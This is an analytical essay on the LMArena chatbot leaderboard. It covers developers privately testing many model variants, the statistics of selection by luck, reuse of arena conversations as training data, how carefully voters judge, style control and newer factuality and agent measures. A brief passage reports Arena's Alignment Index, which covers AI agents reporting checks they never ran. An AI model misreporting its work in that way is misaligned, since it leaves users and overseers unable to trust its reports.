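This is the clearest case of a developer aiming at voters' approval, but it is less clear that the leaderboard was the reason. Meta runs consumer chat products and might have wanted to test a more conversational style anyway. However, in its launch statement it quoted the arena score of a model that people could not download, which suggests the ranking mattered to the company at least as publicity.

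### Twenty-seven unnamed models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), published at the end of April, reported that Meta had other unreleased models on the arena besides the experimental Maverick. The study combined several sources covering two million battles, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and the study began because its staff thought Arena was showing one of their models too rarely. The paper discloses this, and most of its counts come from data that others can check, but the authors and Arena both had a stake in the outcome.

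Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models running under code names which company had made them. If a model kept naming the same company, they attributed it to that company. Using this method, they counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. They found no private models from academic laboratories.

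These counts are approximate because models sometimes give the wrong answer about who made them. The three months fell just before a major Meta launch, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted developers with quieter schedules. They also could not see the private models' scores, so the evidence shows that Meta tested many variants and published one, but not that the published one scored highest.

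Singh and colleagues described the practice as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had room for. It also said it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count only four Cohere variants, all submitted for their own experiments, and say Cohere had never tested privately before. Arena's figure includes image models, which may explain some of the difference.

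Arena also said that a future version of the policy would state explicitly that every developer may test multiple variants. The earlier wording was evidently unclear, which matters because a small laboratory won't test 27 models if it doesn't know it can. Private testing was common by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, published around the site's second anniversary, counted more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

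The timing of releases at the top of the board also suggests that developers had several versions ready. Singh and colleagues note that a Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead a day later. Since a large model can't be developed in a day, Google may have been holding a better version in reserve and released it in response, or it may have planned the date weeks earlier.

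### How much luck can add

Testing many variants and publishing the best one raises the score even if all the variants are equally good. On Kaggle's public items, the same selection effect can make the best of twenty equally good entries look better than it is. On the arena, the effect comes from chance differences in which visitors vote.

Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of s, which is the typical size of the random error. On average, the best score exceeds the truth by:

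expected excess = c(N) × s

Here c(N) is the average of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Each extra variant adds less than the one before, and going from 27 to 50 adds only a quarter of a standard error.

The value of s depends mainly on the number of votes. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1's score had a 95% interval of ±11 points on 2,906 votes. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so s was about 5.6 points. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, the expected excess in points would be roughly as follows.

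| Votes per variant | s | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 5 | 15 | 19 | 21 |
| 3,000 | 5.5 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 12 |

Arena's own simulation gave a boost of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the figure in the table. In November 2026 the top ten models spanned 26 points, so an 11-point boost could move a model several places near the top. It could not plausibly explain the 30 places between the two versions of Maverick. The boost would be nearly twice as large at 1,000 votes, which is now Arena's minimum for listing a model.

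Singh and colleagues gave much higher estimates. In one place they say that testing ten variants adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. If the variants were equally good, the first figure would require confidence intervals of about ±127 points and the second about ±53. A model with a few thousand votes has far less uncertainty than that. Arena rightly objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the width of the bell curve used to produce the original chart. Most of the gain in such a simulation must come from real differences between the variants.

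Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the arena itself by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the two intervals overlapped and the difference was within the expected noise. Each interval was about ±21 points, which implies a standard error (s) of about 11, so two identical models would typically finish about 12 points apart.

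But a developer that can publish either score benefits from the noise. With only two copies and this much uncertainty, the higher score would overstate the model's true score by six points on average. Singh and colleagues used two copies to avoid taking up more of the volunteers' time.

Fresh votes remove this kind of advantage because the luck in the votes a developer used to choose a model does not carry over to later ones. If Arena pools the old and new votes, a 12-point excess from 3,000 test votes would fall to about seven points after 2,000 fresh votes and about one point after 27,000. Leaving out the test votes would remove the excess at once. The developer may still have gained from the higher score, since press coverage is heaviest in the first few days after a launch.

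### Choosing what voters like

Variants of a model usually differ, and if a developer chooses one that voters actually prefer, new votes do not remove that advantage. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant receives enough votes to bring the standard error of its score, s, to 5.6 points. The best measured score would then be about 41.5 points above the average variant. About three of those points would be luck and would disappear after a few weeks of new votes, while the other 38.5 would be real and would remain.

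*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, makes this distinction and treats only luck as a bias. Arena considers helping a developer find its best model part of a benchmark's job. It also argued, in a statement reported by The Decoder, that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

Selecting model variants by voters' preferences produces better models if voters choose the more accurate and useful answer, but it favours confidence or flattery if they choose answers for those qualities. Collecting more votes would not correct this, because it only makes the selection more precise.

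A second Cohere experiment shows how this might work. Late in development, a company typically has several candidate versions of a model that do about equally well overall but lead on different tests. Singh and colleagues entered two such versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. The gap is a little over twice its standard error, so at least part of it is probably real. Cohere's internal measures had rated both as strong candidates, and an arena score could easily have settled the choice. A developer can therefore move towards what voters like without changing how it trains its models, by releasing the version that scores higher in the arena.

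Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed by Arena's first response to the criticism, which stressed that Arena publishes a score only for the model a developer actually releases. He objected that a developer could still test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest, which gives developers an incentive to game the system. He wanted the leaderboard to show how many variants of a model the developer had tested and how each had scored, so that readers could tell a family of models that all did well from a single one that stood out.

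Arena's rule does prevent one abuse, in which a developer attaches the highest test score to a different model. Meta came close to this with Maverick when it advertised a downloadable model alongside the score of another version.

### Conversations as training data

Along with a score, a company that runs its own model receives every prompt that arena visitors send to the model. According to Singh and colleagues, developers whose models ran on someone else's servers often had to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the conversations involving their models.

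Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. This was partly because Arena showed some models much more often than others. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while a model from the start-up Reka appeared in at most 3.3%. Private testing also gives developers data. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from testing one variant to testing three.

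Arena disputed the claim that open models accounted for only 8.8% of the leaderboard and put their share at 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights. Adding open-weight models brings the researchers' own total to 38.6%, close to Arena's. Arena confirmed that it showed the best models more often and said it did so to give visitors a better experience.

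Past arena prompts are useful to a developer because visitors repeat them. Singh and colleagues looked at 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about a fifth of each month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of December's prompts reappeared word for word in January. These figures suggest that a developer with one month's prompts would have already seen some of the next month's test, although the arena is often described as hard to overfit because its questions keep changing.

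To find out how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps. The share of training examples from arena battles was 0%, 30% or 70%, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. The researchers then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the arena, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

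| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a difference far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of 500 prompts. Arena objected that the result is no evidence of gains on the arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed test graded by a model, without human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with those from real battles.

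That correlation is weaker support than it looks, because it shows only that the test puts a varied set of models in about the right order. The test may not do so after a developer has trained a model on similar data. If human voters had agreed with GPT-4o, the improvement would have been worth about 205 points on the arena's scale, but nobody entered the three versions in the arena to check. The experiment is good evidence that arena data helps a model answer arena prompts in a way that another model prefers, but only suggestive evidence that human voters would prefer those answers too.

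Singh and colleagues took the MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to the arena, but the scores show only that the improvement did not carry over to academic knowledge. This kind of training mostly changes how a model answers, so nobody would expect it to add much knowledge. MMLU scores also did not fall steadily as arena data increased, since the version with the most arena data scored higher than the one with a moderate amount. A stronger test would have used other open-ended tasks, such as writing or customer support, with judges who were not arena visitors. If the model had improved on those as well, the arena data would simply have been good training data.

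The experiment also shows only what a developer could do. Singh and colleagues think it likely that companies are using Arena's conversation data, given what is at stake, and Arena openly provides it to help them improve their models. Even without training on the conversations, a company could study them to decide how much mathematics or Russian to include in its training data.

### What developers say

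Few companies describe in any detail how they respond to arena rankings. The most direct statement is Meta's admission that it had optimised a version of Maverick for conversation, which came after people had noticed the mismatch. LMArena has said that testing under code names helps companies "learn about what to release publicly", and that developers differ in how they use and value people's preferences. The second claim fits the finding that some companies test far more than others, but it comes from the arena's organiser, which did not name any developers.

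Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, became suspicious of the arena rankings when a Gemini model ranked far ahead of the rest but worked less well for him than Claude 3.5, which ranked much lower. The Decoder reported that he also noticed small models with little knowledge of the world near the top. This is one expert's experience, and his needs may differ from those of the average arena visitor, but it is the pattern one would expect if some developers had been tuning for the arena and others had not.

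### The testing rules now

In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer had tested more than ten variants at the same time. Under its current policy, Arena marks the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary", however many variants there were, until the model has "enough" fresh votes. The policy gives no number for "enough".

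Arena's policy addresses luck but still lets developers choose which variants to keep. They can test as many as Arena's capacity allows and withdraw one at any time. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every test result permanently and to limit each developer to a small number of variants, perhaps three at a time, but the policy does neither. Only 20% of battles have to be between two public models, so unreleased models can appear in the rest.

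Arena did adopt a recommendation about retired models, and now keeps a public list of them. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 public models hardly ever appeared in battles any more, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired.

The rules would also apply to another case like Maverick. Arena lists a model before its general release only if the developer publicly promises to release it within two weeks and confirms in writing that the listed and public versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Models must stay available for at least 30 days after launch, which makes it harder to enter a version just for the ranking.

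A smaller change concerns the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still let developers of public models choose the system prompt. A company could therefore make its model friendlier or its answers longer on the arena alone, without retraining. The current policy no longer mentions this option.

Developers still receive data when they test unreleased models on Arena. Under LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a company that tested such a model could receive up to 20% of the votes as samples. Under the present rules, which set no percentage, Arena shares conversation data from these tests to help developers improve their models. Arena treats this data as a benefit of taking part, whatever Singh and colleagues showed about its value.

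### Payment from the companies on the board

Since September 2025, Arena has also sold evaluations. LMArena's *AI Evaluations* offers model developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how their models perform with the site's visitors, with samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery dates. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports annualised revenue of $30 million when the company raised money in January 2026. By June it had reached $100 million. Constantin notes that this income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring, so the $100 million figure is an annualised rate of spending at one moment.

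The research firm Sacra reports that Arena's customers pay by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, and that they can test unreleased versions of their models. This gives Arena a financial reason to want more private testing. Singh and colleagues proposed a limit of three variants per developer. That limit would probably have cost Arena little in April 2025, when it had no commercial product, but could now reduce sales to its biggest customers.

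TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* points to a conflict of interest in Arena's funding. Arena's founders respond that their method is structurally neutral. The company has promised to evaluate all models in the same way, whatever its commercial interest, keep the leaderboard free, and reserve a sizeable part of its traffic for public and open-source models.

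Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outside researchers can check the calculation for errors. It would be much harder for them to tell whether a paying customer had tested more variants than a competitor, because the policy does not require Arena to publish how many each company tested. The evidence reviewed here does not show that Arena has changed a ranking to please a customer. The more realistic concern is that Arena will be slow to restrict a practice its customers pay for.

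Arena's revenue is also indirect evidence about developers' effort, since companies would be unlikely to spend money at this rate on a measurement they ignored. But Arena's customers include businesses that do not build models, and a developer might pay for the analysis to find its model's weaknesses even if it cares little about its rank.

### What a causal claim would need

The evidence shows that developers test heavily on the arena, at least one built a version for the arena's voters, and the data they receive could help them do more of this. We can't conclude that publishing the rankings caused any of it without knowing what developers would have done otherwise. Arena has published a leaderboard since its first week, and every developer can see it, so there is no unexposed group to compare them with. Companies also had good reasons to build models that people like before any arena existed.

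The effect of the public rank is also hard to isolate because developers get private scores and people's conversations from the arena too. A company might test 27 variants to rank first publicly, or because strangers' honest reactions to each one are useful in themselves. The student contests on Kaggle had a similar problem, since the groups without a leaderboard did not see their own scores either. If the private scores and conversations account for most of the response, taking down the public leaderboard would change little.

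Nobody outside the companies knows how many hours or how much computing power they devote to arena performance, either. The count of private variants covers only three months and relies on models correctly naming their makers. To tell whether developers have changed what they optimise for, researchers would need the arena scores of unreleased variants, and results on other tests for both released and unreleased ones.

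Arena has added leaderboards for particular languages and tasks at different times, which might serve as natural experiments. Researchers could check whether models started to improve faster in a category once it had its own ranking, compared with categories that did not yet have one. Visitor behaviour hints at such an effect. Singh and colleagues found that Chinese prompts rose from 5–7% of the total in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, then fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. The new board may have drawn people in for a while, although Arena may have added it because Chinese use was already growing.

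Arena could run a better experiment, because it controls what developers see after a private test. It could give every developer the votes and conversations from their test but tell only a randomly chosen half where their model would rank. If the developers who learned their rank then tested more variants than the others, that would be a change in effort. If their released models also gained more on the arena than on other tests, that would be evidence that the rank had also changed what they optimised for.

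## How arena voters judge and what moves their effort

How carefully arena voters read partly determines whether tuning a model for them improves it. Voters get most of what the site offers whether or not they vote well.

### What a voter gains and what care costs

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, identify free and easy access to AI models as the main attraction of an arena. Visitors can also try unreleased models, satisfy their curiosity about which model they preferred, and influence the ranking. Arena counted more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes by June 2026, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Some of those conversations took place in modes that don't ask for a vote, but the ratio suggests that most people come to use the models. (Arena's count is far above the 10 million comparisons that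 Constantin reported for the same month, so the two figures probably cover different things.)

None of these benefits gives visitors much reason to read the answers closely. They see the models' names whichever answer they pick. A single vote also has very little influence. For a model with 27,000 votes, one more win against an equally rated opponent adds about a hundredth of a point to its score.

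Arena describes checking facts by hand as slow and labour-intensive, and found an average of five checkable claims in each answer on the Text board. Since each vote compares two answers, a thorough voter would have about ten claims to look up before choosing.

People who need an answer have more reason to check it. Goedecke, in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, distinguishes between judging answers for the sake of it and using a model to get work done. Someone debugging a program will soon find out which answer works, while someone who asks a question only to compare models may never find out. Goedecke asked about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India, received two long answers that broadly agreed but stressed different points, and could not tell which was better. Arena similarly says of its own data that as models improve, obvious failures become rarer and the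 remaining differences are harder to see. Voters now have to work harder to find a difference than they did in 2023.

### Pay, personal standing and bets

Arena does not appear to pay its voters or show them how they compare with one another. Its *Product Changelog* (2026), which covers May to October, lists no feature of either kind.

Yupp, a rival site, did pay users for feedback. According to Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, users who compared answers and gave feedback received a scratch card worth up to 250 credits, or 25 cents. They could withdraw at most $10 a day and $50 a month, and each prompt cost them credits. The reviewer noticed that ticking more feedback options seemed to bring a larger reward. This is one person's impression of a partly random payment, but if it was right, Yupp was paying users to give more feedback, whether or not they read the answers more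 carefully.

AI Directory reports that Yupp closed less than a year after launching. TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching with $33M* says it had signed up 1.3 million people and offered 800 models. The founders blamed weak demand and the rapid improvement of AI models, so the closure is weak evidence about the quality of paid votes.

Some people may also have money at stake in Arena's ranking. Polymarket, a betting site, runs markets on which company will have the top model on a given date. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* describes one that uses Arena's leaderboard with style control on. The market pays out on the exact order, however small the gap, and the final tiebreaker for equal scores is the alphabetical order of the companies' names. Anyone who both bets and votes has a financial reason to favour one company's models.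 Hidden model names make this harder, and there is no direct evidence that bettors have changed a ranking.

### Careless, hostile and arbitrary votes

Zhao and colleagues describe three sources of poor votes: people who don't care which answer they pick, people who want to promote a particular model, and people who try hard but face a choice with no clear right answer.

To test how much careless voting affects rankings, researchers took about 55,000 public battles among 64 models and treated the votes as correct. They then replaced a share of the votes with random ones and recalculated the ranks of three models.

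| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

When 10% of votes were random, two of the three models moved five places, one down and one up. Llama-2-13b-chat fell at 5% but rose at 10%, which suggests that much of the movement depended on which votes happened to change. The three models together appeared in fewer than a tenth of the battles, an average of under 2,000 each, so their ranks were easy to shift.

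With enough votes, random voting would mostly narrow the gaps between models rather than change their order. Suppose careful voters prefer one model to another 60% of the time. If a tenth of all voters choose at random instead, that model will win 59% of the time, and its rating lead will shrink from 70 points to 63. Careless voting does more harm when it favours one kind of answer, for example if hurried voters tend to pick the longer one. Zhao and colleagues had no way to estimate how many voters are careless.

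Hostile voters deliberately push ranks in a chosen direction. In the same simulation, each of the three models rose at least four places when 10% of the votes were made to favour it. Organised voting can therefore shift ranks. Arena's defences include bot checks, limits on how often one internet address can vote, and the filter for unusual voting patterns. In July 2025 Arena tightened two other filters. One removes about 10% of votes because their prompts repeat too often, and the other removes just under 4% because the visitor tried to find out which model was answering.

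The arbitrary votes are harder to deal with. Zhao and colleagues asked four motivated computer science undergraduates, with no time limit, to rate answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system, on thesis, organisation, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the highest of the 20 results was 27 and several were below zero. Agreement was low even when the answers came from GPT-3.5 and the much stronger GPT-4o.

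An arena therefore can't identify careless voters just by looking for people who disagree with the majority. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking voters to explain their choices, or comparing each person's overall ranking of the models with other people's, since individual quirks tend to average out. They think even arbitrary votes have some value, because if thoughtful people can't agree on which of two answers is better, the models may be about equally good at that task.

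### Two votes at the top

A ranking can also depend on a few votes cast in good faith. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leading model. Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, or about 0.003%, swapped two versions of GPT-4 at the top. Removing three changed which model came fifth.

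In both of the decisive votes, the second-placed GPT-4 had lost to a much lower-ranked model, one 43rd and the other 45th. Under Bradley-Terry scoring, losing to an opponent it should beat 95% of the time lowers a model's score almost twice as much as losing to an equal. But two upsets could decide the ranking only because the two leaders were almost level. Huang and colleagues found that rankings were generally easier to overturn where the gap in scores was small.

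They deliberately chose the most damaging votes, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. The rankings on the larger boards of 2026 may not be harder to change, because the top models' scores are so close. In September, two points separated Claude Fable 5 from Claude Opus 4.6. I roughly calculate that removing about 150 of Fable 5's wins against equal opponents, or about 0.002% of the board's nine million votes, would have closed that gap.

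Huang and colleagues ran the same test on other rankings.

| Ranking | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

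MT-bench is a set of 80 prepared questions, and Huang and colleagues suggest that its careful questions and expert graders made its ranking sturdier. The experts can't be the whole explanation, since the ranking was also fairly sturdy with an AI judge. MT-bench also compared only six models, so the leader probably had a larger lead. The basketball ranking uses game results instead of votes, yet removing 17 results would change the top team, so a fragile first place is not evidence that voters were careless.

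### How often voters pick the better answer

The lowest estimate of voters' accuracy comes from Surge AI, which analysed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells ratings of AI answers by paid workers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid votes are poor.

Surge's article gives two examples of voters preferring a wrong answer. One answer misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The other treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Both are clear mistakes, but the article does not explain how Surge selected the 500 votes, who judged them, or whether the judges knew which answer had won. It also gives no measurement to support its claim that voters skim for two seconds.

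The meaning of Surge's 52% disagreement rate depends on how Surge counted ties. If voters and graders could choose only A or B, random choices would disagree half the time, so 52% would mean that the votes had almost nothing to do with the graders' judgement. But Arena also allows ties, and if Surge counted a disagreement whenever a grader saw a tie and the voter picked a side, many of the disagreements would be minor.

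Arena's votes as a whole can't be close to random, because random votes would give all the models about the same score. They are also predictable. Arena trained a model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score newer models, and the resulting ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from real votes. So voters reward much the same things from month to month, but those things could include length and confidence as well as accuracy.

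Independent evidence suggests that votes reflect both style and substance. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, asked crowd workers, experts and AI models to judge answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Caoui, however, used LMArena data to estimate how much people benefit from better models, and attributed 61% of the average user's gain to improvements in the models' intelligence, rising to 71% for coding. But Caoui infers what people value from what they choose, so the estimate can't show whether they chose correctly.

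Arena has since measured accuracy more directly, using AI agents to check more than two million factual claims from real battles by searching the web. In July 2026 it reported that 87% of the claims on the Text board were true. If errors were independent, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one error. The actual share is likely to be lower because errors probably cluster in the same answers, but voters must often face false claims that they could catch only by looking them up.

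Models that voters preferred were only slightly more accurate on average, a relationship Arena describes as a weak positive correlation. The comparison uses models' overall scores, so it does not show how often voters chose the less accurate of two answers. Arena could calculate this from the roughly 130,000 Text battles it audited, which would give much better evidence than Surge's 500 votes.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

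In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group then running Chatbot Arena, introduced style control to separate what an answer contains from how it looks. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four differences between the answers to the Bradley-Terry model: their length and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. In simplified form:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

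Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Each z is the difference between the answers on one feature, and each γ measures how much that feature sways voters. LMSYS calculates each difference as a proportion:

z = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B), then rescaled

A difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

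LMSYS estimates the strengths and the γ values together from the votes. It fitted the model three times, with different features included.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length mattered most. If the rescaling makes each unit one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of the time, an advantage of 43 points. That is more than the 26 points that separated the top ten models in November 2026, although voters' tastes may have changed since 2024. A one-unit difference in lists would be worth about five points. Formatting seems more important when the statistical model leaves out length, probably because longer answers also tend to have more lists and headers.

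The adjustment moved some well-known models a long way. The ranks below allow ties.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On a separate board for difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, while Grok-2-mini fell from fifth to thirteenth. These shifts suggest that some small models owed much of their position to long, heavily formatted answers, but they don't show that the developers intended this.

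Style control can also lower a model's score too far. Answers with step-by-step reasoning are usually longer, and they may also be right more often. LMSYS acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of correctness using votes alone, because nobody assigned the lengths at random. A proper test would give voters longer and shorter versions of the same answer.

The original adjustment also doesn't correct for styles it doesn't count. A friendly tone, flattery or unwarranted confidence would still raise a model's score, which may be why the experimental Llama 4 Maverick lost so few places under style control. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Arena gives the same warning about that version, since a positive tone may accompany a better answer. In August 2025 Arena also found that style influenced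 votes differently on its Search board, and it returned that board to unadjusted scores while it studied the difference.

### Measures beyond votes

Arena now offers a ranking that combines votes with its fact checks. In each audited battle, the answer whose claims are more likely to be true on average wins on factuality. Arena then looks for the single set of scores that best fits both kinds of result, which in simplified form means minimising:

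(1 − w) × mismatch with votes + w × mismatch with factuality results

The weight w is 25% unless Arena changes it. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one, so a model could do well on factuality by avoiding such claims. The votes are meant to penalise these unhelpful answers. At launch, readers had to switch on the combined ranking, and the main ranking still used votes alone.

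Most of the top models lost points as the weight on factuality rose. OpenAI's and xAI's models generally gained or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady. Arena also found that nearly every developer's preference scores had risen over time, but that only OpenAI had steadily improved its factuality as well. This could mean that most developers were aiming for approval more than accuracy, but it could equally mean that accuracy is harder to improve.

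For agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web search, Arena abandoned pairwise votes in June 2026. It assigns models to sessions at random and compares what happens. The first version averaged five measures:

- whether users marked the task as a success
- whether they praised the work more than they complained
- whether the agent fixed mistakes when users corrected it
- how quickly it recovered from failed commands
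- whether it tried to use tools that did not exist

The first three still depend on users' judgement, so convincing but incomplete work could score well. But users have more reason to check, because they have usually asked for something they want. By 13 August the board covered 1.79 million sessions and 49 models (Arena, 2026).

Two of these measures gave models no credit for avoiding errors. The score for responding to corrections rewarded a model for fixing a mistake, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. The score for failed commands left out sessions in which nothing went wrong. A developer aiming at these scores would have had little reason to prevent errors. Arena revised both scores in September and October 2026.

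In October Arena also introduced an Alignment Index, which compared 27 models over 90,000 agent sessions. It covers problems a user could easily miss, such as an agent reporting checks it never ran. Arena increasingly relies on AI judges for this kind of work, but these judges are also biased. In September, Arena reported that AI judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people did.

### Experiments on what voters see

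No published experiment appears to have shown the leaderboard to some arena voters and hidden it from others, or to have told voters how well they judged. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomised trials of length and formatting, but none of the research posts Arena lists between November 2025 and November 2026 announces results from one.

Arena's conversion of ordinary chats into battles comes closest. It changes how people come to vote, since the battle interrupts a conversation they had already started. But these conversations also have longer, harder prompts and more coding, so their votes could differ from votes in regular battles because of the prompts as much as the voters' care.

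Until March 2026, people voting for Arena's video leaderboards on the chat service Discord could judge videos that someone else had requested, and several people could judge the same pair. Arena kept a separate ranking based only on votes from the people who wrote the prompts. Researchers could use these records to test whether people judge differently when the request was their own, although the onlookers chose which videos to vote on.

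Arena could easily test the effect of feedback directly by showing a random half of its voters how often they had picked the more factually accurate answer, then comparing the two groups' later votes on battles it had already fact-checked. The number of votes and the time spent on each would measure effort, and the share of votes for the more accurate answer would show whether the choices had improved. The MovieLens and Mechanical Turk studies suggest that such feedback could lead some people to vote more and others to leave, so Arena would also need to count the voters who did not return.

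## Where arenas differ from games

Without an experiment on an arena itself, predictions about arenas have to rely on evidence from games, contests and paid rating work. Six differences between those settings and arenas affect how far that evidence applies. The judgements below about which results should carry over, weaken or reverse are inferences.

### Voters have no rank of their own

In most of the experiments, the people who saw a rank could respond to it, but arena voters have no rank. The MovieLens comparison led light raters to rate more films, and the emails to Mechanical Turk workers discouraged them. These findings would become relevant to voters only if Arena started telling them how they compare with each other.

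For now, rank feedback can influence voters only through the models' ranks. Someone who has looked at the leaderboard might favour an answer that sounds like the top model, much as Codeforces contestants seem to have chosen targets partly by rating colour. Voters don't see the models' names until after they vote, so this bias should be much weaker on an arena and limited to voters who think they recognise a model's style.

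Developers do see their rank, but they respond as companies. An engineer disappointed by tenth place can't close the project, and the manager who sets the budget may not be disappointed. Companies should therefore show weaker versions of effects that probably depend on personal feelings, such as the extra effort from Oxford students who came first or last. Effects that depend on weighing costs against the chance of winning should carry over better. Mid-skilled Topcoder contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, and a company facing more rivals might likewise cut its budget.

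### A scoring rule that developers can learn

The only way to score in Flappy Bird is to get the bird past the pipes. Arena's scoring formula is also fixed, but what wins a vote depends on voters' taste, which developers can study and train for. What game studies find about effort may still apply to arenas, but they are a poor guide to what people optimise for. MovieLens is probably a better guide, because members seem to have turned from rating films to tagging them once tags earned points.

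Contest theory offers some idea of who would be most tempted. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model a contest in which entrants divide their effort between two kinds of work. Creative work, such as devising a new method, pays off more for people with more ability. Mechanistic work, such as trying out thousands of settings, helps everyone equally, and AI makes it more productive. In simplified form:

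expected score = f(creative work, ability) + g(mechanistic work, AI capability)

In this model, competition makes weaker entrants, but not the strongest, do more mechanistic work than they would alone. Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to count the techniques in nearly 1,500 Kaggle scripts written before ChatGPT. Stronger entrants used roughly 50% more creative techniques and about the same number of mechanistic ones. This fits the theoretical model but doesn't test its claim about competition, because all the scripts came from contests.

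Adjusting a model's tone and length is probably the nearest equivalent in an arena, because a developer can do it without better research. If so, developers that are behind have the most to gain from it. Meta's experimental Maverick ranked second and the released version ranked 32nd, which is consistent with this but is only one case.

### Many entries for one developer

A developer can enter several near-copies of a model in an arena, keep only the best score, and benefit from luck alone. A player who replays a game level a hundred times also keeps only the best score, but has to play every time and may improve with practice.

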